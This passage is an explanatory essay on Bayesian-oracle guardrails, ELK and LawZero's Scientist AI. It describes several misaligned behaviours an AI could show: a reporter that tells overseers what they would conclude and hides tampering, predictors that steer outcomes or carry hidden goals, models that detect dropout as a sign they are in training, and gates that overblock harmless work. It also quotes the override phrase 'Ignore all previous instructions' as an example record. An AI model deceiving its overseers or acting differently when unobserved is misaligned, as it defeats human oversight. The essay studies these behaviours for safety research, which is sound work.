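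The true risk is then no higher than the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts (Proposition 4.5, the harm bound). This guarantee holds for all times at once, so the gate can apply it before every action without adding another 10 per cent chance of failure each time.

### The bounds for the matching program

To apply these results, the hospital has to choose an error level and a prior. Suppose it gives each of the three theories a prior of one third, so that the true theory has a prior of one third whichever it is. With an error level of 10 per cent, δ × P(i*) is 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033.

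The largest product in the table is 0.018, so the weak bound is 0.018 ÷ 0.033, or 54 per cent. The tighter bound requires α to be below 0.033, and this example uses 0.03. The first theory is always included. The second needs a posterior of at least 0.03 × 98 per cent, or 2.9 per cent, and is included because its posterior is 8 per cent. The third needs 3 per cent but has only 2 per cent, so it is excluded. The tighter bound is the highest risk among the remaining theories, which is 20 per cent.

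At an error level of 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0167. If α is 0.016, the threshold for including the names-only theory is 1.6 per cent, which the theory meets.

| Rule | Error level 10% | Error level 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged forecast | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Weak bound (Proposition 4.3) | 54% | 108%, so no limit at all |
| Harm bound (Proposition 4.5) | 20% | 90% |

The averaged forecast does not use an error level, so it is the same in both columns. Both harm bounds would block the plan under a limit of 5 per cent. Under a limit of 25 per cent, the choice of error level would determine whether the plan is allowed, so the hospital has to fix that level in advance. If it chose the level after seeing which one let the plan through, the guarantee would no longer hold.

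Adding theories makes the rule stricter. With a thousand equally likely theories and an error level of 10 per cent, α must be below 0.0001, so any theory with a posterior of 0.01 per cent can block a plan.

The set also helps when more data cannot distinguish between two theories of harm. Suppose harm is a wrong merge under one theory, and a wrong merge that appears in the complaints log under another. Both theories predict the same observations while the log is accurate. Bengio and colleagues show that, for a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories as long as the recording works. If tampering with the log counts as harm under the true theory, the gate could therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

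### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a bandit, a small game modelled on slot machines, in which the agent pulls one of ten arms at each step. Each arm has ten known features, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of counted features it has, and the actual reward varies around this average with a variance of 1. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, updates its beliefs after each reward, and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards.

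If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This level is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm. Seeking reward therefore conflicts with safety, because the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several limits on the probability of an explosion. One used the averaged forecast, two used Propositions 3.3 and 4.5, and one was given the true list, which was hidden from the others. Even the guardrail with the true list allowed many deaths at a limit of 10 per cent, which is loose for a run of 25 steps. At low enough limits, it allowed almost none.

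With the averaged forecast, there were no deaths at low limits and frequent deaths at higher ones, usually with less reward than with the cheating guardrail. The guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and deaths were frequent, but it rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the averaged forecast, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. Proposition 3.3 assumes independent data, which the game did not provide, but its guardrail was about as strict as the one from Proposition 4.5 with a low α.

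In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. The bound from Proposition 4.5 exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The frequent overestimates came from less dangerous arms, where they matter less.

These results only weakly support using the cautious rule in practice. Each hidden list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and a 90 per cent guarantee needs an α ten times smaller. At values that small, the guardrail rejects almost everything. On the other hand, the game favoured the averaged forecast, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. A hospital could not be sure that its oracle's prior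 was right, and the game did not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

### What the theorems take for granted

The true theory has to be among those that the oracle considers. The paper's appendix gives an example where it isn't. A coin is fair, but the oracle considers only two theories, one giving heads a 60 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent. The posterior never settles, and the oracle repeatedly becomes almost certain of one wrong theory and later of the other.

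According to the paper, the convergence result for independent data can be adapted to such cases, with the theories closest to the truth in place of the true theory. This doesn't restore the bound on harm, because the theory that best predicts everyday hospital records may be wrong about the rare merge that hurts a patient.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the paper, argues that this assumption brings back the original problem. To verify it in an open-ended setting, someone would have to show that the oracle's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The critique adds that this is not a refutation and that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly. The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. The designers of the bandit know there are only 1,024 possible lists because they built the game,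 and engineers may be able to list every setting of a matching program, but they cannot list everything that might happen in a hospital.

The theorems also require the set of theories to be countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the unknown is the program's error rate, which could be any value between 0 and 1. Under a smooth prior, each exact value has probability zero, so δ × P(i*) is zero and no usable α exists. Rounding the rate to the nearest tenth of a per cent gives a countable list, but the true rate will usually lie between two entries.

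The theorems use the exact posterior, but a trained network would only approximate it. In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose leaving a margin for this error. If the hospital's limit is 5 per cent and the oracle's estimates are almost always within 1 percentage point of the exact posterior, the gate should block anything above 4 per cent. This works only if someone can measure the error, including for unusual plans.

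One objection is that obtaining such an oracle is harder than deciding what to do with its forecasts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* does not present a working oracle, and it lists six open problems, including how to compute the posterior, how to search for a cautious theory fast enough, and how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability. Bengio replies in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that estimates of the posterior can be made to converge on the exact one as computing power grows, without unlimited data. More computing power would then make the guardrail safer, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios more powerful AI makes things worse. That is a reason to pursue the approach, but extra computing power only brings the oracle closer to the right average over the theories it already has, and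 cannot add a theory that is missing.

### When harm is rare

False blocks can be costly even with an accurate gate, because most plans are harmless. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful, and the gate catches 90 per cent of the harmful plans and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million plans, the results are:

| | Harmful plans | Harmless plans |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 9,999 |
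| Passed | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 blocked plans are harmful, or 0.9 per cent. The gate still lowers the rate of harm among the plans that run from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. But staff reviewing the blocked plans would find more than a hundred harmless plans for every harmful one.

Security researchers met the same problem with intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the rate of false alarms is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Lecture slides on *Intrusion Detection* from the University of Texas at Austin give an example in which attacks are much more common. If 1 per cent of traffic is an attack, and the detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of attacks and 90 per cent of harmless traffic, about 92 per cent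 of alarms are false. According to the slides, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable the system or ignore it.

A gate that checks every action can repeatedly interrupt a long job, even if it rarely blocks a harmless action by mistake. If each harmless action has a 1 per cent chance of being blocked, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing 500 harmless actions without a false block is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. On average, the gate would stop the job five times. To keep the chance of any false block below 5 per cent, the gate would have to wrongly block no more than about 1 harmless action in 10,000.

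A second check can reduce the number of harmless plans that are blocked. Suppose a slower oracle reviews every blocked plan and releases those it considers harmless. If it has the same error rates as the first oracle and its mistakes are independent, then out of a million plans, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless ones would stay blocked, so 45 per cent of the remaining blocks would be correct. However, the number of harmful plans that get through would rise from 10 to 19.

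Sending a plan back for revision also makes a false block less disruptive, but unlimited resubmission gives the planner more chances to find a plan that the oracle misjudges. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list overcaution first among their open problems, because a simple theory may fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, which would give the oracle evidence against such theories.

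### A limit for each action and a limit for the run

Small risks add up over a run, so Bengio and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds, one for each answer the predictor releases and another for the whole deployment. They mention a risk budget as one way to connect the two. If the hospital allows a total risk of 5 per cent for a job, the gate can add up the predicted risks of the agent's actions and stop the job safely before the sum exceeds 5 per cent. If the forecasts are right, the total risk stays within the limit. In a job with 50 equally risky actions, each action could carry a risk of up to 0.1 per cent.

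A shield is a gate that replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safer ones. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without ever interfering with a safe agent. The proof is for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models where each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.

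Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and an action that certainly causes harm, and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one room stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both causes harm every time. A shield monitoring the agent in one room cannot observe what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the harmful action in both rooms, an agent that would choose it in both exceeds the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would have chosen it only there and was therefore within the limit.

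This result depends on the shield having access to only one path through the possible events. An oracle that receives the whole plan, including its branches, can add up the risk of what the planner proposes for both rooms before anything runs. That is an advantage over the shield, as long as the agent follows the plan.

### Harmful compared with what?

The calculation behind the 5 per cent limit assumed that doing nothing is harmless. Suppose instead that the hospital's old server is failing, so that leaving the records there carries an 8 per cent risk of losing appointments, while moving them carries a 6 per cent risk. A gate with a 5 per cent limit would block the move and leave the hospital with the higher risk. So the gate should compare the risk of acting with the risk of not acting.

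The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues forecasts harm with and without the release of an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that harm occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the set amount is 0.69, the guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would double the odds of harm. In the hospital example, the rule would allow moving the records, since that lowers the odds of harm.

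A purely relative rule ignores the absolute size of the added risk. This guardrail would allow a plan that raises the probability of harm from 30 to 45 per cent, because the odds do not quite double, but it would block one that raises it from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. A gate could combine the relative rule with a limit on how many percentage points of risk a plan may add.

Bengio and colleagues say their rule assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. Where abstaining is itself risky, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis and an agent needs a cautious default action. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if its risk is higher by more than a set amount. Suppose the hospital could also move its records with an extra backup, at a risk of 2 per cent. With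 an allowance of 1 percentage point, this shield would block the ordinary move, even though that move is safer than doing nothing. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an absolute limit first. If no action meets the limit, the shield instead allows actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one, so the agent always has an option.

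Whether an action counts as harm can depend on the default action it is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) includes this default in its definition of harm and notes that it need not be "do nothing". If the agent merges duplicate records for every clinic except one, it has harmed that clinic's patients if the default is to merge everyone's records, but not if the default is to leave all records alone. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them, and accepts that reasonable people may disagree about the default.

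Comparing outcomes with and without an action can also classify the action as harmless because the same damage would have happened anyway. Suppose a faulty script would wrongly merge the same two records tonight if the agent didn't. The patients would be no better off without the agent's action, so it doesn't count as harm under this comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts this counterfactual account with a causal one, under which an action harms someone if it causes the harm. A hospital that wants its agent never to cause a wrong merge would need to include that in the harm specification.

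An earlier step can change the baseline too. Once the agent has frozen the booking site, stopping also leads to lost appointments, so a risky next step may look acceptable by comparison. The gate can avoid this by comparing the whole plan with never starting it.

The gate also has to compare the options within each theory. Suppose that under one plausible theory the old server is failing, and the risk is 30 per cent if the records stay and 10 per cent if they move. Under another, the copying tool is faulty, and the risk is 1 per cent if they stay and 25 per cent if they move. If the gate compares the worst case for each option, moving looks safer, at 25 per cent against 30, even though it adds 24 percentage points of risk under the second theory. The gate should instead calculate the added risk under each theory and take the largest result. Proposition 4.4 supports this rule too, because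 once the true theory is in the set, the largest added risk in the set is at least as high as the true added risk.

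## How could an oracle be trained to say what it expects?

The bounds on harm assume that the oracle's answers match its posterior, but ordinary training may not produce such an oracle, because trainers reward the answers that look right to them. If a network internally represents that a plan will cause damage its trainers would never notice, training may teach it to answer that the plan is safe.

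### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this problem. Its example is an imaginary AI that runs the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The AI's predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. Its planner searches for sequences whose forecast footage people would like. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the forecast footage.

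Some sequences make the footage look good without protecting the diamond, for example by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. A good predictor still forecasts the footage correctly, and people approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show unless its internal state somehow represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and ask how to train a system to report it. Extra cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all.

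A natural first attempt is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about what is happening. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they cannot judge. Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If that state records what is at every position in space, for example, it finds the diamond's position and reports whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

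Here is how they would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, because nobody watching the footage could label the fake correctly. Both reporters therefore give the same answers in training and have the same loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. If people did label a perfect fake, they would label it "yes", so the human simulator would score better than the honest reporter.

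The hospital would face the same problem if it trained its oracle on staff reports. "No appointments will be lost" and "Staff will find no lost appointments" are either both true or both false whenever the staff check properly. But if a plan loses appointments and also deletes the list that the staff would check against, the first statement is false and the second is true.

### Why better training data may not be enough

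Christiano and colleagues work through possible remedies as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a conceivable case where the method would still produce a dishonest reporter.

The builder might have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks only a few others and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and is penalized in training. The breaker then proposes a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter does well on every training case but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

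AI assistants could teach people that physics, so that they could label those cases as well. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its loss, and acquiring some knowledge this way may take much less computation than research that people can follow. A future network might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the computation needed by a system that could also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, because they expect developers to have strong incentives to build whatever works best. People could also adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but the breaker answers that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber.

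If the data cannot distinguish the reporters, training could instead favour a property that only the honest one has. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. A dishonest reporter could meet this requirement by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a human would consider possible after watching the footage.

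These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but they don't show how often it would. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and they think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution. They study the worst case because a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to replace it. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

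### Turning claims into records of who claimed what

Language models face a version of this problem because a network trained to continue text estimates what somebody would write next, which may differ from what is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that calibration does not help, because a network can be perfectly calibrated about what people write without being calibrated about what is true. Adding "only make true statements" to the prompt does not help much either, since people who receive that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the network has learned from them. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes a similar point about the standard training method, which rewards a model for giving high probability to its training text, so that a lie repeated a million times in that text becomes very probable.

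LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the Scientist AI, a predictor meant to be trained on human text without learning to imitate the people who wrote it. The 2025 paper divides the system into a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues focuses on a single Predictor that receives a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

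Before training starts, a process called contextualization rewrites the data. It marks each record either as a factual observation or as a communication act, meaning that someone said something. Direct measurements, the output of programs that have been run and proven statements count as factual. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, with its source, place and date attached. In the paper's example, a website's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated this in 2025. Applied to the hospital, the rule would give records like these:

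| Before | After | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| "Our copying tool never skips a record." | On 3 March 2026, the vendor's website claimed that its copying tool never skips a record. | Communication act |
| 48,210 | A count on 4 May 2026 found 48,210 records on the old server. | Factual observation |
| "Ignore all previous instructions." | On 5 May 2026, an email to the booking desk contained the words "Ignore all previous instructions." | Communication act |

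The record of the vendor's claim is true even if the tool skips half the database. Whether the tool skips records becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor has to infer because it never observes it directly. The user can then ask for the probability of "The tool skips records" or of "The vendor says that the tool skips records", which is about the vendor's behaviour. This distinction is meant to separate the direct translator from the human simulator, which would answer with what people say when the user asked about the tool.

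Keeping the source also helps the Predictor deal with repetition. Suppose ten web pages say that the tool never skips a record, and the claim has a 50 per cent probability before the Predictor reads them. Each page is twice as likely to say this if it's true than if it's false. If the pages are independent, the odds double ten times and the probability rises to 99.9 per cent. If all ten copied the vendor's press release, they count as one piece of evidence and the probability rises to 67 per cent. With sources and dates, the Predictor may be able to tell whether the pages are independent.

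Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contextualization has to take sides on whether moral claims can be true. They reply that everyone can agree that someone said torture is wrong, whatever they think about the truth of the claim. The Predictor is not guaranteed to find moral truth, and their argument for its accuracy covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

Outside mathematics and science, the data would contain hardly any factual records, so the Predictor might never learn what a factual question means there. To prevent this, the design requires that whenever the system explains why someone made a claim, it considers the possibility that the claim is true. Every claim in the data therefore gives the Predictor some practice in judging facts. This ensures that the Predictor assigns a probability to "the tool skips records", but not that it gives those words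 their ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues treat the claim that it does as an assumption to test.

People also have to decide which statements count as facts and which count as claims. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is a conclusion drawn from many measurements. The paper says that communicated scientific theories should count as communication acts, but also that designers may treat some scientific statements as facts. A false statement recorded as a fact would do more damage than a fact recorded as a claim, because the Predictor treats facts as certain but can still assess whether a claim is true.

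### Direct and explained predictions

In addition to contextualized data, the Predictor's training uses a new objective that penalises any difference between its answers and the Bayesian posterior. The prior can favour theories with short descriptions, as long as it does not favour any outcome.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so training cannot compare the Predictor's answers with the right ones. Bengio and colleagues specify which properties the penalty must have but do not choose one formula, and they describe training as removing inconsistencies. For example, the hospital's oracle should not give a 4 per cent chance of lost appointments if it also gives a 10 per cent chance of a partial copy and a 100 per cent chance that a partial copy loses appointments. At least one of the three answers must change. Consistency alone is not enough, because the oracle could achieve it by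 lowering its estimate for a partial copy to 4 per cent, which would conflict with the data on how often the copying tool fails.

The Predictor can answer in two ways. A direct prediction comes straight from the network, which is fast but may be unreliable for unfamiliar questions. For an explained prediction, a second trained component called the Explainer proposes statements that may bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, then repeatedly sets them as true or false at random according to those estimates. It predicts the outcome each time and gives the average as its answer.

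For the hospital's move, the Explainer might propose "the tool copied every record" and "the outside clinic still writes to the old server". About 88 of 100 random draws would combine a full copy with the clinic no longer writing to the old server, in which case no appointments would be lost. The average risk of losing appointments would be about 12 per cent. The hospital also receives the two statements, so its staff can see what the forecast depends on and phone the clinic. But if the Explainer never proposes anything about the clinic, the average will leave out part of the risk, however many draws it includes.

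Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's statements to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a theorem than a first impression does. The Explainer does not determine what is true, because the Predictor assigns every probability. A plausible story that does not support its conclusion should therefore show up as an inconsistency and raise the penalty.

### No reward for what an answer brings about

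A predictor can also improve its score by changing the world to fit its forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive. It allows training to penalise an answer for differing from the posterior, but never for what happens after someone receives the answer.

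Besides reinforcement learning, this rule excludes choosing between versions of the oracle by their results in deployment. Suppose LawZero trained ten versions, lent each to a hospital for a year, and kept the one whose hospital lost the fewest appointments. That would select for influence as well as accuracy, since an oracle could do well by frightening staff out of risky but useful moves. Keeping the version with the most accurate forecasts over the year would also break the rule, because an oracle can make its own forecasts come true. The developers may choose between versions only by how well they do on data collected before deployment. They can still add the year's events to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

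The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers. An oracle that could not do so would be useless for checking plans. The rule forbids only choosing between predictors because of those consequences.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. For any rearrangement of possible futures that keeps the past and every prior probability unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. Training therefore cannot favor one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

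In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. Its movement depends on the forecast, so that any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent comes true. A predictor could therefore steer the marker towards position +10 without making an inaccurate forecast. It would forecast a 75 per cent chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was left of +10, and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was right of +10. A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this. Swapping left and right gives an equally likely set of futures, so if it forecasts a 75 per cent chance of a step to the right at +5, it must forecast a 75 per cent chance of a step to the left at −5, which would push the marker away from +10.

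The protection has gaps. Steering towards position 0 passes the test, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. Few real situations are as symmetrical as this line, and the paper does not analyse how many useful symmetries a realistic set of questions would have. The requirement applies to the training process, not the finished Predictor, whose random errors may favour one side. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, though they think developers could build it into the objective.

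### When the system returns no prediction

An honest answer can still be dangerous. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. The guardrail compares the risk of harm if this number is released and if it is withheld. The Predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing it would cause harm, so the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead.

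This guardrail evaluates answers by their consequences, which training must not do. Bengio and colleagues see no contradiction, because the guardrail is part of what they call the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, and auditors can read its stated criterion. The scaffold can also search databases or run programs, which is their answer to the objection that a system without agency could not compete with one that gathers its own information. Any document the scaffold brings in must go through contextualization before the Predictor uses it.

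A gate that receives "noprediction" has no number to compare with its limit, so it needs a cautious default, such as blocking the deletion of the old copy.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Even with an honest objective, training stops before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. The second half of the 2026 paper is about whether an imperfect Predictor's errors might happen to serve a harmful goal.

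A dangerous predictor, in the paper's definition, is one that raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount over its whole deployment, even with the guardrail in place. The comparison is with a system that never answers:

added risk = log-odds of harm if the guarded predictor answers − log-odds of harm if it never answers.

If the set amount is a doubling of the odds, and the harm has a 1 per cent chance when the system stays silent, a predictor is dangerous when deploying it raises that chance above about 2 per cent.

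The argument covers harms that no single mistake could cause. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with the Predictor as its guardrail. If the chatbot needs 100 harmful messages per user, the Predictor must wrongly approve 10,000 messages for all the harm to occur. If 1 predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the chance of a predictor making all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000. Bengio and colleagues say this number is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

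The errors are probably not independent, because a network's errors often have a common cause. If the Predictor has learned to treat friendly messages as harmless, and every harmful message is friendly, one flaw produces all 10,000 errors. If 1 predictor in 100 has that flaw, the chance of making all 10,000 errors is 1 in 100.

The theorem avoids this calculation by working with shares. It groups possible predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with about the same total penalty. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's internal numbers are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

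probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose that in each band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. Then the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share within each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall probability is an average of those shares, so it can't exceed the same bound.

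The bound is therefore only as convincing as the argument that two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. For R_shell, they offer a geometric argument. If a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with a million dimensions, and only 100 of those dimensions matter for the harm, those 100 account on average for 0.01 per cent of the squared error. If a predictor is dangerous only when they account for 10 per cent, the paper's formula puts the share of dangerous predictors below 1 in 10 to the power of 129,000.

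Trained networks do not make errors in random directions, though. According to the paper's appendix, the advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss and contain a large part of the band. The flaw about friendly messages could be such a case if few training questions concern harm. The design therefore also requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so that errors on them significantly increase the loss.

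The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. No training signal rewards a predictor for bringing about the harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they shared some other property that it favours. Bengio and colleagues extend this argument to an inner optimiser, a goal-seeking process that might arise inside the network without being trained for. To cause harm, it would have to either reveal its goals in the Explainer's statements or keep up a coordinated pattern of false forecasts, and they expect such patterns to be rare. This gives a reason to expect C_bad to be small, but not an estimate of its size.

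The theorem also requires a safe target. Even if every answer matched the posterior and passed the guardrail, many small risks could add up to more than the set amount. Bengio and colleagues assume that this does not happen and say that developers would have to check this assumption for each deployment. Under the same assumption, they give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, its added risk approaches that of the posterior, but this result does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early.

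### What the safety case leaves out

The guarantee is relative to the posterior, which can be wrong. If the data contain nothing about the outside clinic, the posterior may assign a low risk to the hospital's move. An oracle that reports that low risk is honest in the paper's sense and does not count as dangerous under the theorem, even though appointments will be lost.

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate answers. In plan checking, one mistaken forecast may be enough to destroy the hospital's old records. The theorem addresses the fear that an oracle might approve bad plans as part of a sustained pattern. For other bad approvals, the hospital needs the 2024 bounds or something like them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, repeats these limits and adds that the paper's argument does not cover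 larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. A planner paired with an oracle is such a system. The paper also leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact, or when someone designs the prior or the data to make the posterior harmful.

Contextualization so far exists only as a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm. Even rare errors could be a problem at scale. If the training data contained ten billion claims and the software wrongly marked one in a million as a fact, the Predictor would learn 10,000 unverified claims as certainties. Marking doubtful records as communication acts reduces this risk, and Bengio and colleagues suggest quality checks and more frequent abstention for the errors that remain. They also expect contextualization to give some protection against planted text, since a planted claim is only evidence that someone made it. An attack on the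 contextualization software itself could bypass this defense.

### Does the design solve the problem of the diamond?

Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. Because the Predictor uses the same language for observed and unobserved facts, a user can ask it directly whether the diamond is in the vault. The Explainer must state its reasons in words, and the penalty for inconsistency should expose reasons that don't fit the answer. They acknowledge that the network may still contain information that its statements never reveal. They add that their safety theorem does not need a full solution, since an optimiser hidden in the network would still need a rare pattern of false forecasts to cause harm.

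The counterexample from 2021 applies to the meaning of the statements. In the hard cases, nobody directly observes whether "the diamond is in the vault" is true. A network could treat this statement as meaning "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", which would explain what observers say at least as well. Its answers could then be consistent with each other and still be those of a human simulator.

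The paper replies that the ordinary meaning should prevail because it explains more with fewer assumptions. One fact about the diamond accounts for the guard's report, the insurer's valuation and a jeweller's test, in any language, while a strange meaning would need adjustments for each. This is close to Lopez-Paz's own proposal to judge a statement's truth by whether it holds up across different settings, not by its probability in one of them. He does not discuss the Scientist AI, and Bengio's approach differs from his because it still relies on probabilities.

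That reply works well when some measurement contradicts the observers. If a jeweller later finds that the stone is glass, a network that used the observers' conclusion in place of the fact would predict the jeweller's result badly. The reply works less well for a fake that passes every test in the data, the case that worries Christiano and colleagues. In discussing the prize, ARC also considers cases where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's internal state, so a preference for short explanations could favour the wrong reporter. The design therefore probably narrows the problem to harms that leave no trace in any measurement, but nobody has shown how many harms that includes.

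### Cost, timing and the missing experiments

A Scientist AI would take a lot of computation to train and run. The Predictor has to be trained from scratch, because a network already trained on ordinary text has learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle learn everything a language model learns from the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Explained predictions also take more computation than direct ones. If the Explainer proposed five statements, each draw would need six evaluations, five for the statements and one for the outcome, so a single forecast using 100 draws could take about 600.

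The 2025 paper proposes a short-term guardrail in case the full design comes too late, as its critics fear. Developers would build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which means training it further for the new task. This would be much quicker, but the fine-tuned model could keep the imitative habits that training from scratch is supposed to avoid, and the paper offers weaker assurances for it.

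Experiments could show how much of the argument holds for a real network, but the 2026 paper contains none. LawZero's research page listed three works in late November 2026, and none reported a test of a trained Predictor. Two describe the Scientist AI proposal and the risks that motivate it.

Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and their colleagues tested whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. While a model processed one sentence of a text, they either set some activations to zero, as in a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. Then they asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or which of the two methods they had used. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all find the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also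 learn to distinguish the two methods from examples in the prompt. Qwen3-32B could do so to some extent without examples, and its accuracy rose with the strength of the disturbance.

This matters indirectly for the oracle, because developers often use dropout only in training. A model that detects dropout might have a clue that it is being trained, and could behave differently afterwards. The experiment does not test whether contextualization or consequence invariance would prevent that.

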